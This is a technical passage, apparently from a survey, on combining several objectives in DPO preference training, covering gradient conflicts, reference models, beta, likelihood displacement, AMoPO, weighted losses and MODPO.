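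Two objectives that disagree on the same pair therefore have gradients in exactly opposite directions. At a margin of 1.0, for example, the factor is −0.269 for an objective that prefers the first response and +0.731 for one that prefers the second. With equal weights, the margin shrinks to zero, where the gradients cancel. No method of combining the gradients can find a better direction for this pair, because both lie along the same line.

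A useful compromise can only come from averaging over different pairs. The directions differ between a question about cookery and one about weapons, so the policy can learn to favour the fuller answer about cookery and the safer answer about weapons.

The conflict rate $c$ gives a rough estimate of how much two objectives' gradients oppose each other at the start of training. At that point $q$ is 0.5 for every pair, so every factor is +0.5 or −0.5. If the directions for different pairs were equally long and at right angles, the cosine between the two gradients would be $1 - 2c$. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions.) This gives −0.2 for the Reddit summaries and −0.55 for helpfulness and brevity in HelpSteer, where 77.4% of pairs conflict. Real directions overlap, so measured cosines will differ. With separate datasets, no pair has two labels and nothing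 cancels exactly, but the objectives can still conflict if their pairs move the same parameters in opposite directions.

### The common starting value

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every margin is 0 and every loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, regardless of the objective, dataset or $\beta$. The losses therefore share a common scale, which separate reward models lack. Vári-Kakas and colleagues rely on this scale when they treat a higher loss as a sign that an objective is further from convergence.

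The losses all start at the same value, but the lowest value each can reach depends on how noisy its labels are. If an objective's labels are right 95% of the time and the errors are random, the lowest expected loss is about 0.20. If they are right 75% of the time, it is about 0.56. A loss of 0.60 would mean that training had hardly begun on the first objective and was nearly complete on the second. A method that gives more weight to high losses may therefore favour the objectives with the noisiest labels.

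The starting loss also changes if the policy already differs from the reference model when training begins. In OGC-DPO, for example, each round continues from the previous round's policy but keeps the original model as the reference, so only the first round is sure to start at 0.693.

### Choosing the reference model

The reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, as *β-DPO* (2024) notes. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used checkpoints that already followed instructions, without further fine-tuning.

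Training with several objectives could use several reference models, such as a cautious one for harmlessness and a knowledgeable one for helpfulness. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tested mixtures of references, though with a single set of labels. They trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters against seven reference models with 0.5 to 14 billion, using 5,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF.

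With six of the seven references, ordinary DPO ranked unseen pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF more accurately than every mixture. On UltraFeedback, one mixture had a slightly higher average, and some of the others failed to train because of numerical errors, possibly caused by the longer responses. The choice of single reference mattered little. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference model mainly keeps the text coherent, while the preference pairs supply most of the training signal. They compare the reference model's role to ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero to keep them stable, not because zero is thought to be the correct value.

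They measured accuracy on pairs rather than the quality of generated answers, and the policy was small. Still, the result gives little reason to complicate the losses with a separate reference for each objective. The gradient formula also supports this conclusion. Giving an objective its own reference would change its $q$ but not the direction $\nabla_\theta s$, so it could not remove a conflict on a shared pair.

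### Choosing beta

Beta determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to fit a preference label. To reach a margin of 1.0, the policy must multiply the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by $e^2$, or about 7.4, when $\beta = 0.5$. The loss therefore levels off after a smaller change in the policy when beta is larger.

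In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that a smaller beta generally improved performance until the constraint became too weak. Vu and colleagues used 0.1 for two to five objectives, while Vári-Kakas and colleagues needed 0.5 for four because training was unstable at lower values. The number of objectives probably doesn't explain this difference. Vu and colleagues trained small add-on matrices (LoRA), while Vári-Kakas and colleagues updated every parameter, and the two groups also used different models and learning rates. Developers should expect to retune beta for each set-up.

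Each objective can have its own beta, but different values would implicitly weight the objectives. At the start of training, the gradient of each loss is proportional to its beta, so doubling an objective's beta would double its gradient.

A large beta can also make the objectives look more compatible than they are. Vári-Kakas and colleagues remark that the shared pull towards the reference model is "artificially aligning gradients", particularly when beta is large. They offer this as a possible reason why conflicts were mild in their experiments, not as something they measured. For objectives that share pairs, splitting the gradient in two shows how it could happen:

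$$\sum (q - Y_k)\,\nabla_\theta s \;=\; \sum \left(q - \tfrac12\right)\nabla_\theta s \;-\; \sum \left(Y_k - \tfrac12\right)\nabla_\theta s.$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every objective. It is zero at the start, and as the policy moves away from the reference model it grows and pushes the margins back towards zero. With a larger beta, $q$ moves away from one half after a smaller change in the policy, so the first sum grows sooner. The second sum contains the labels, and therefore all the disagreement between objectives. Comparing the objectives' gradients at the first step shows how much the data conflict, because the first sum is still zero.

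### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. In the earlier example, training raised the preferred response's log-probability from −46 to −40 and lowered the other's from −54 to −58. If training had instead lowered them to −50 and −68, the log-ratios would be −4 and −14. The margin would still be 1.0 and the loss 0.313, but the preferred response would be about 55 times less likely than before training.

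Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability moves to other responses, and the loss does not control which ones. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on single prompts with one-word answers. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In the smallest model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01.

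They trace the effect to preferred and rejected responses that the model represents in similar ways. The update pushes the model towards one representation and away from the other. When the two are nearly the same, most of what they share cancels, including their meaning, and the remaining difference may favour an unrelated or opposite answer. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on test data as well as training data, and identifies UltraFeedback as a dataset likely to contain similar responses, because its responses to each prompt come from different models.

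Preference training for harmlessness can make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose responses were most similar in the model's internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

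Other remedies change the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compared several on a 410-million-parameter model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the model before preference training.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
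| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO-Shift weakens the rejected response's term in the loss throughout the dataset, while Mouiche and Bahi's own method, Gate-DPO, weakens it only when the rejected response is already improbable. Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, and IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed gap. IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same gap but had very different effects on everything else, so the gap alone is a poor measure of how well training went. The model was small and was trained for five or six passes over the data, whereas one pass is common, so the drift is probably larger than in a typical run.

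These experiments used one loss at a time. With several losses, the gradient formula suggests that opposing pulls partly cancel on a shared pair where the objectives conflict, which limits displacement. On a pair where the objectives agree, it suggests that the losses all push the same way, so any displacement is at least as strong as with a single loss of the same total weight. The most worrying case is a pair of two similar refusals in a harmlessness dataset, like the pair of bare refusals in Vu and colleagues' data. Training on it could move probability towards compliance, and the helpfulness loss might well reinforce the change. All the losses could fall while this happens, but tracking the average log-probability of the preferred responses separately for each objective would reveal the problem with almost no extra computation.

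### AMoPO: dropping the reference model

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, remove the reference model altogether. In place of the log-ratio they use the average log-probability per token, an idea from an earlier single-objective method called SimPO. Write $a_k(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_k)\,/\,|y|$ for this average, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The loss is then

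$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\alpha_k\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_k(y_w) - a_k(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight of objective $k$, and $x_k$ is the prompt rewritten to include the objective and a score for it. Dividing by length stops long responses from losing merely because they contain more tokens.

Unlike in the per-objective losses above, the preferred and rejected responses here are the same for every objective, and only the prompt changes. Because each objective has its own prompt, the model could in principle learn a different implicit reward for each, which would avoid the limit of a single reward. But the loss does not require this, because the preference labels are the same for every objective. Conflicts between objectives can appear only in the scores in the prompts.

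AMoPO sets each objective's weight using the probabilities that the model assigns to the response tokens. For each objective, it computes the mean and variance of these probabilities and draws a number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It then converts the numbers into positive weights that sum to one. An objective on which the model is more confident tends to get more weight, so the weakest objective tends to get the least. The differences are small, since means of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would give weights of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 before any random variation. The real means are probably closer together because the responses are identical and only the prompts differ, so much of the variation in the weights is likely to be noise.

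The sampled weights performed about the same as fixed equal weights on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, raising three of four win rates by less than one percentage point and lowering the other by 0.8 points. The gains were about 4 points with 32 billion parameters, and 8 to 13 points on Llama-3.1-8B. The tables have no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the method suits some models better or whether the results vary between training runs.

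Liu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, with helpfulness, correctness and instruction following as the objectives. GPT-4o judged the answers against GPT-4's on two benchmarks of general instructions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B | Arena-Hard, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 66.8% |
| SimPO | 56.1% | 64.2% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
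| MODPO | 52.8% | 63.4% | 55.7% | 68.8% |
| AMoPO | 58.5% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 73.4% |
| AMoPO with a reference model | 43.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 65.6% |

AMoPO's claimed 28.5% improvement over earlier methods is the average of 14 relative gains, two of which, 163.5% and 122.0%, are over a single weak competitor, ORPO. Without ORPO, the average is about 9.5%. On the 7B model, SimPO, which has only one objective, comes within 2.4 points of AMoPO on both benchmarks, so much of AMoPO's advantage over DPO may come from length normalisation rather than from handling several objectives.

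Liu and colleagues found that scores on the three objectives rose together in training, so they also tested harmlessness and brevity, which are more likely to conflict with helpfulness. AMoPO scored best on all of them, but its lead over MODPO on the 14B model was small, with 85% of answers harmless against 84%. The prompts came from AlpacaEval 2, which is not designed to elicit harmful answers. Five people who rated 60 answers on a scale from 0 to 4 also put AMoPO first, ahead of MODPO by 0.08 points on helpfulness and 0.02 on correctness.

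AMoPO has no reference model, so its loss depends on how probable the policy currently finds each response, whereas the DPO loss depends on how the policy has changed since training began. Suppose a preferred response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and a rejected one has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −58. The averages are −2.0 and −1.45 per token. With AMoPO's $\beta$ of 0.8, the margin is −0.44 and the loss is 0.94 before training begins. The losses therefore don't share a starting value as they do in DPO, and a response with a higher initial average log-probability starts with an advantage, whatever its quality.

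The loss also no longer corresponds to maximising reward under a KL penalty, so beta only scales the margin and does not hold the policy near any particular model. Only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy drifts. Adding a reference model made the results worse in the ablation (last row of the table), which suggests that these short runs did not need one. But the beta for that version is not reported, and 0.8 would be a strong constraint.

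Omitting the reference model saves only a modest amount of memory. A frozen reference model always gives the same log-probabilities, so a developer can compute them once before training and then unload the model. AMoPO also has to process each pair once per objective, because each objective has a different prompt.

### The cost of separate gradients

Adding the losses together requires only the gradient of the sum, but methods that compare or adjust the objectives' gradients need one gradient per objective. Papers disagree about whether computing these separate gradients is practical.

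He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, call such methods infeasible for large models. With $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters, comparing every pair of gradients takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations, or $10^{12}$ for ten objectives and ten billion parameters. *One Model for All* (2026) likewise objects to the extra backward passes, the computations that produce gradients. Both papers replace the comparison with an upper bound that takes less computation, but they work with reinforcement learning, so their shortcuts do not carry over directly to DPO losses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues, who computed separate gradients for four DPO losses, found the overhead of comparing them negligible next to the forward and backward passes.

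The arithmetic supports the second view on computation. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so $10^{12}$ operations on a ten-billion-parameter model is about as much computation as training on 17 tokens. The extra backward passes need not add much either. When each objective has its own batch of pairs, the model has to process every batch anyway, and the only change is that the gradients are stored separately instead of summed. When the objectives share pairs, they can share the forward pass, but each still needs its own backward pass because the factor $q - Y_k$ varies from pair to pair. Vu and colleagues avoid these separate passes when selecting labels, since they handle one pair at a time and can reuse its direction for every objective.

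Memory is the tighter limit. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, and four take 56 GB, more than the 48 GB on the graphics card that He and Maghsudi used. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model, for which four gradients take about 21 GB, on a card with roughly four times as much memory as He and Maghsudi's. LoRA almost eliminates the problem, because 50 million trainable parameters need only 0.1 GB per gradient.

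Adding computation to each step can also reduce the total if training then needs fewer steps. On a small robotics benchmark with seven objectives, *MAdam* (2026) added two sampled gradient computations to each step of CAGrad, a method that already computes one gradient per objective. The combination reached the same error with 33% fewer steps and 20% less total computation. Whether language models would benefit similarly is an open question.

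## Adding the losses with fixed weights

The simplest way to train on several per-objective losses is to give each one a fixed weight and add them up. With non-negative weights $w_k$ that sum to one, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(\theta).$$

Papers call this DPO loss weighting or linear scalarisation. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs from each objective's dataset.
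2. Compute the log-probability of every response under the policy, and look up the reference model's.
3. Average the DPO loss within each batch, multiply each average by its weight, and add the results.
4. Backpropagate once through the sum and update the parameters.

As with weighted rewards, each choice of weights needs its own training run. Zhou and colleagues used six weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 for their safety task. Averaging the loss within each batch (step 3) keeps the number of pairs from acting as an extra weight.

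### What the policy converges to

Suppose that two objectives label the same pair of responses, $y_0$ and $y_1$, and that the policy is unrestricted, meaning that it can give any response any probability. Let $p_k$ be the probability that objective $k$'s label favours $y_0$. As before, $s$ is the policy's margin of $y_0$ over $y_1$, and $q = \sigma(s)$ is its predicted probability that $y_0$ is better. The expected weighted loss on this pair is

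$$-\sum_k w_k\big[p_k\log q + (1-p_k)\log(1-q)\big] = -\bar p\log q - (1-\bar p)\log(1-q), \qquad \bar p = \sum_k w_k p_k.$$

The derivative of the weighted sum of losses with respect to the margin is $q - \bar p$, so the sum is smallest when the policy's predicted preference $q$ equals $\bar p$, the weighted average of the objectives' preference probabilities.

A weighted sum of rewards has a different optimum from a weighted sum of losses. If $\Delta_k$ is objective $k$'s reward for $y_0$ minus its reward for $y_1$, the optimal policy for the summed rewards has a margin of $\sum_k w_k\Delta_k$. Adding rewards averages these gaps before applying the logistic function, whereas adding losses applies it to each gap and then averages the results.

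The order can change which response wins. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, and $y_0$ is far more helpful (a gap of +4) but somewhat more harmful (a harmlessness gap of −1.5).

| What is averaged | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted average | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gaps | +4 | −1.5 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Preference probabilities | 0.982 | 0.182 | 0.422 | −0.31 |

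Weighted rewards favour $y_0$ and weighted losses favour $y_1$, both by small margins. Even so, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that assigns the two responses equal probability, the policy would choose $y_0$ over $y_1$ 82% of the time under weighted rewards and 4% of the time under weighted losses.

The ranking flips because the logistic function flattens out. A gap of 4 already gives a probability of 0.98, so a larger gap adds almost nothing. Even an infinite helpfulness gap would leave the margin at −0.29. For $y_0$ to win, the helpfulness weight would have to be above 0.40 when adding losses, but only above 0.27 when adding rewards. When the gaps are small, the logistic function is nearly straight and the two methods give nearly the same margin. If both gaps were a tenth as large, the margin would be 0.014 with losses and 0.015 with rewards.

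*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) derives the same mismatch for labels from several types of user, with each type's share of the population serving as its weight. The paper improves the approximation with a term that depends on the variance of the gaps. In the example above, this correction would lower the predicted preference from 0.537 to 0.478, which would reverse the ranking but cover only about half the distance to 0.422.

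Flattening also has the advantage that no objective can contribute more than its weight, because a preference probability, unlike a reward, always lies between 0 and 1. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines losses instead of rewards in image and video models to stop rewards with large values from dominating. Its loss for each reward is linear in a score between 0 and 1, obtained by normalising and clipping the reward. Adding the losses therefore amounts to averaging the clipped scores, and clipping bounds these scores as the logistic function bounds preference probabilities.

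When objectives have separate datasets, the effective weights also depend on the prompts. If a kind of pair makes up a share $d_k$ of objective $k$'s data, the same derivation gives $\bar p = \sum_k w_k d_k p_k / \sum_k w_k d_k$. For example, if questions about weapons make up 9% of the harmlessness data and 1% of the helpfulness data, equal nominal weights give harmlessness an effective weight of 0.9 on those questions. The developer may want this, but cannot see it from the nominal weights alone.

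### Mixing the labels instead of the losses

Since the weighted loss depends on the labels only through $\bar p$, a developer can average the labels before training and compute a single loss. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, do this with lists of responses. Each objective $k$ has a distribution $p^{(k)}$ over the responses to a prompt, with more probability on better ones. Their method, λ-DPO, trains the policy on the mixture

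$$p^{\lambda}(y_i\mid x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p^{(k)}(y_i\mid x)$$

with a cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so for fixed weights $\lambda$ this loss equals the weighted sum of the per-objective losses on the same lists. It has the same optimum and the same flipped rankings.

Sun and colleagues also draw $\lambda$ at random during training so that one model can handle many trade-offs. In their formulas, however, the policy does not take $\lambda$ as an input. The loss averaged over random weights therefore equals the loss at the average weights, so uniform sampling has the same optimum as fixed equal weights.

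λ-DPO raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.4% to 63.3% for Llama 3-8B, compared with ordinary DPO, and from 60.5% to 61.5% for Qwen2 7B. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they say little about trade-offs between objectives. Putting all the weight on helpfulness or all of it on honesty gave averages only 0.02 points apart.

### One hard label per objective

Most datasets record a single label per objective for each pair, which makes $p_k$ either 0 or 1. On a conflicting pair, $\bar p$ is then simply the weight $w$ of the objective that prefers $y_0$, and the margin settles at

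$$s = \log\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

This value does not depend on the reward gaps. With a helpfulness weight of 0.3, the margin is −0.85 whether $y_0$ is slightly or much more helpful. On a pair where the objectives agree, $\bar p$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training pushes the margin up without limit.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding result for a single objective when a proportion $\alpha$ of raters prefer one response. The optimal policy's odds of that response over the other are the reference model's odds times $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. Replacing $\alpha$ with the weight shows how strongly the trade-off depends on $\beta$. The table assumes that the reference model assigns both responses equal probability.

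| Weight on the objective that prefers $y_0$ | Margin | Chance of $y_0$ over $y_1$, $\beta = 0.1$ | Chance of $y_0$ over $y_1$, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.02% | 16% |
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 1.7% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | +0.41 | 98.3% | 69% |
| 0.7 | +0.85 | 99.98% | 84% |

With a beta of 0.1, almost the whole trade-off lies between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so a sweep in steps of 0.2 would miss it. If the models cluster at the two ends of the range, a developer could try weights closer to one half or a larger beta.

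*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that when the labels for a pair always agree, the reward difference has to go to infinity. The policy then overfits however strong the KL penalty is.

Real training does not reach these limits. A network sees each pair only a few times and treats similar pairs similarly, so labels that differ between similar pairs partly average out, and $p_k$ is in effect somewhere between 0 and 1. Training also falls short of its optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that four models trained with DPO or RLHF gave the preferred response the higher length-adjusted probability on only 53–54% of pairs. Perfect training would have given between 73% and 98% (median over a range of betas). The formulas are therefore better at predicting the direction in which the weights move the policy than how far it moves.

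### Several responses and the Borda count

With one pair, an unrestricted policy can match $\bar p$ exactly. With three or more responses to a prompt it usually cannot, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry preferences is not in general a Bradley-Terry preference. The policy then has to settle for the best fit. If every pair of responses is equally common in the data, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each response $y$,

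$$\sum_{y'}\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'}\bar p(y, y').$$

The right-hand side adds up how often $y$ beats each alternative, which is its Borda count up to a constant factor. The left-hand side increases with $\hat r(y)$, so the implicit rewards rank the responses by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this theorem for pooled data. Here the objective is the hidden context, and its weight is the probability that it produced a label. The developer can choose how much each objective counts, but the responses are still ranked by Borda count.

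Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as the average reward if each response's deviations from its average reward follow the same distribution, independently of the other responses. Helpfulness and harmlessness are unlikely to meet this condition, because detailed instructions for making a weapon would score very differently on the two objectives, while an ordinary recipe would not.

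A Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses that applies directly to two objectives with equal weights.

| Response | Reward on objective A | Reward on objective B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data. If response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives, DPO ranks response 2 above response 1, but at 4% it ranks response 1 higher. More data would not fix this, because the result already assumes unlimited data. Rewards estimated from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys give an indication of how often such reversals might occur in practice. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking. Adding many responses of one kind to a preference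 dataset, such as short refusals, can therefore change how the policy ranks the others.

### Optimal in loss and optimal in reward

If every weight is above zero, a policy that globally minimises the weighted sum of the losses is Pareto optimal in those losses. If another policy had a lower loss on one objective and no higher loss on the rest, its weighted sum would be lower too. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines the Pareto front on the losses, whereas Zhou and colleagues aim for policies that maximise weighted rewards. A policy on the Pareto front for the losses is not necessarily on the front for the rewards, or vice versa.

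For a single pair, weighting the losses is equivalent to weighting the rewards with different weights. In the example with gaps of +4 and −1.5, a loss weight of 0.3 on helpfulness gives the same policy as a reward weight of 0.22. But the equivalent reward weight varies between pairs. With gaps of +1 and −1, the same loss weight corresponds to a reward weight of 0.31. A policy trained on weighted losses therefore trades helpfulness for harmlessness at different rates on different prompts.

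That is inefficient in terms of reward. If each objective is scored by its average reward minus the KL penalty, an unrestricted policy is Pareto optimal only if it maximises the weighted reward with the same weights on every prompt. For example, suppose two equally common prompts have the gaps above, the reference model assigns all responses equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. A policy that uses a reward weight of 0.2275 on both prompts then beats the loss-trained policy on both objectives, but only by 0.004 and 0.001. In this example, the choice of weights matters far more than the inefficiency.

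A different loss on the same labels could in principle recover the average reward. Shirali and colleagues construct one for when every type of user (here, every objective) labels every pair and has equal weight. It uses only the pairs on which all the labels agree. With the earlier gaps of +4 and −1.5, if labels are independent random draws, both objectives favour $y_0$ with probability 0.179 and both favour $y_1$ with probability 0.015. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 2.5, the sum of the gaps, and half of that is the average gap of 1.25.

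The drawback is that 81% of the draws in this example conflict and go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model can be guaranteed to recover the average reward only if it discards the disagreements. MODPO avoids this problem by using a separate reward model, and in theory it recovers the weighted rewards exactly.

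One test of the agreement-only loss used Llama-3-8B and pairs from HH-RLHF, relabelled by three simulated users who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The labels for each pair were redrawn until the users agreed, so the training set did not shrink as a real one would. Ordinary DPO on the pooled labels ranked test pairs in line with the average reward 67.4% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the agreement-only loss and 89.6% for a separate reward model trained on the pooled labels. In this test, averaging the users' labels instead of their rewards thus lowered DPO's accuracy by about 4 points, while using DPO instead of a reward model lowered it by about 22.

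### Whether fixed weights can reach every trade-off

A common objection to fixed weights is that they miss parts of the Pareto front. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) calls this a fundamental limitation, and Ren and colleagues write that varying the weights yields the complete front when the front is convex. The geometry behind the objection is sound. Suppose only three models are available, with losses of (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.55). The balanced model is Pareto optimal because neither of the others beats it on both losses. But if the weights sum to 1, its weighted loss is always 0.55, while at least one of the others has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. No fixed weights will select the balanced model, because it lies in a non-convex part of the front.

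For DPO losses and an unrestricted policy, the Pareto front is convex. Each whole response $y$ has a logit $\ell(y)$, an unnormalised log-probability. The margin $s$ between two responses is $\beta$ times the difference in their logits, minus a constant from the reference model, so it is linear in the logits. The loss $-\log\sigma(s)$ is convex in the margin, as *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) also notes, so each objective's loss is convex in the logits. Averaging the logits of two policies therefore gives a third policy whose loss on each objective is at most the average of theirs.

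Suppose two objectives have opposite hard labels for the same pair of responses. A policy that predicts 0.3 has losses of 1.20 and 0.36, and one that predicts 0.7 has losses of 0.36 and 1.20, so their average loss is 0.78 on each objective. Averaging their logits gives a policy that predicts 0.5 and has a lower loss of 0.69 on each. If the Pareto front is convex, every Pareto optimal point minimises the weighted sum of the losses for some choice of weights.

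The conclusion still holds although language models produce logits for tokens rather than whole responses, because the shape of the front depends only on which distributions over responses the policy can represent. If fixed weights do miss part of the loss front, the cause must be either the network or the training. A network of limited size may be unable to represent the policy halfway between two others, which can make part of the front non-convex. The losses are also not convex in the network's parameters, so gradient descent can stop at a poor critical point, or the run can end too early. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that gradient descent shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor at each step in a simplified analysis where the DPO loss is strongly convex around its optimum, but no such guarantee holds for a language model's parameters.

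Published fronts often show win rates or reward scores instead of training losses, so a dent in one of them may also come from the mismatch between loss and reward. If the scores are averages over many conversations, a developer can fill the dent by choosing at random between two trained models for each conversation. The average scores then lie on the straight line between the two models' scores, although each user still gets one model or the other rather than a compromise between them.

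Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, make the related objection that weighted sums of rewards rule out policies that favour the worst-served objective. This is true of individual responses. If three responses have rewards of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), no weights rank the balanced response first. But the objection does not hold for the average scores of an unrestricted policy with a KL penalty, because the policy that maximises the lowest average score also maximises a weighted sum, for weights that the developer does not know beforehand. Xiong and Singh's own algorithm relies on something similar, since it turns the non-linear problem into a series of linear ones with changing weights. The practical difficulty is finding the right weights, and even then a weighted sum of rewards will not ensure that every answer is balanced.

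Fixed weights can miss parts of the front, but there is little direct evidence on how much they miss in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* compared them with a search method that does not require convexity, on reducing bias in small classifiers. The two fronts looked similar, though the search method covered much of its front with fewer sets of weights. That agrees with the table for hard labels, where most of the weights gave nearly the same policy.

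### When the summed step raises a loss

A different objection concerns the path that training takes. Chen and colleagues argue that the weighted gradient can miss a direction that improves both objectives. Suppose that a model has two parameters, and that the gradients of the helpfulness and harmlessness losses are

$$g_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad g_2 = (-0.8,\,0.6),$$

with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted gradient is

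$$g_0 = 0.6\,g_1 + 0.4\,g_2 = (0.28,\,0.24).$$

Each training step moves the parameters by $-\eta g_0$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. To first order, each loss changes by $-\eta$ times the dot product of its gradient with $g_0$. The helpfulness loss falls by $0.28\eta$ and the harmlessness loss rises by $0.08\eta$, so the weighted sum falls by $0.136\eta$.

The step $-\eta(g_1 + g_2) = -\eta(0.2,\,0.6)$ lowers each loss by $0.2\eta$. With these gradients, the weighted step lowers both losses only if the helpfulness weight is between 0.44 and 0.56. This range narrows as the gradients oppose each other more directly.

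A loss can rise without training having failed, because the trade-off the developer asked for may require it. For example, the harmlessness loss may have to rise if training starts from a model that is already very cautious. As long as some direction lowers both losses, the weighted gradient cannot be zero, so gradient descent has not finished. It stops only where $\sum_k w_k g_k = 0$, and such a point is Pareto critical by definition.

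The convergence theorem that Chen and colleagues prove for their own method, which corrects the weighted gradient, includes the plain weighted sum as the case with no correction. For smooth losses and a small enough step size, the smallest squared gradient norm over $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,T}.$$

With the usual starting loss of 0.693, the bound is $1.39/(\eta T)$. Halving the bound on the gradient norm takes four times as many steps. The bound has no term for the noise from small batches.

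The path the losses take matters more when training is short, as in the usual single pass over the data. If the run ends while the harmlessness loss is still above its starting value, the developer gets a less harmless model than the chosen weights would eventually have produced. Logging each loss separately shows whether this has happened. If the losses are still moving in opposite directions when the run ends, the result depends on the length of training as well as the weights.

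## One loss with the other objectives as a reward margin

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed MODPO, the first widely used extension of DPO to several objectives. It trains the policy on preference pairs for one objective, the *primary objective*, and adds a margin to the DPO loss to account for the others. For each of the other objectives, a separate reward model scores both responses in a pair, and the difference between the two scores is the *reward margin*.

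MODPO averages rewards, so in theory it has the same optimal policy as multi-objective RLHF but doesn't require reinforcement learning. A weighted sum of losses instead averages preference probabilities.

### Deriving the loss

Let helpfulness be the primary objective, with reward $r_1$ and weight $w_1$, and let harmlessness have reward $r_2$ and weight $w_2 = 1 - w_1$. The derivation follows DPO's, with one extra step.

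**The optimal policy for the weighted rewards.** The goal is to maximise the average of $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$ minus the KL penalty. The weighted sum is itself a reward, so the earlier formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ still holds:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x).$$

The developer cannot fit this equation directly, because each label covers only one objective and none covers the mixture.

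**The primary reward on its own.** Solving for $r_1$ gives a quantity for which labels do exist:

$$r_1(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_1}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - w_2\, r_2(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)\right].$$

Under the Bradley-Terry preference model, the probability of a helpfulness label depends on the difference in $r_1$ between the two responses. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel in this difference, as they do in DPO.

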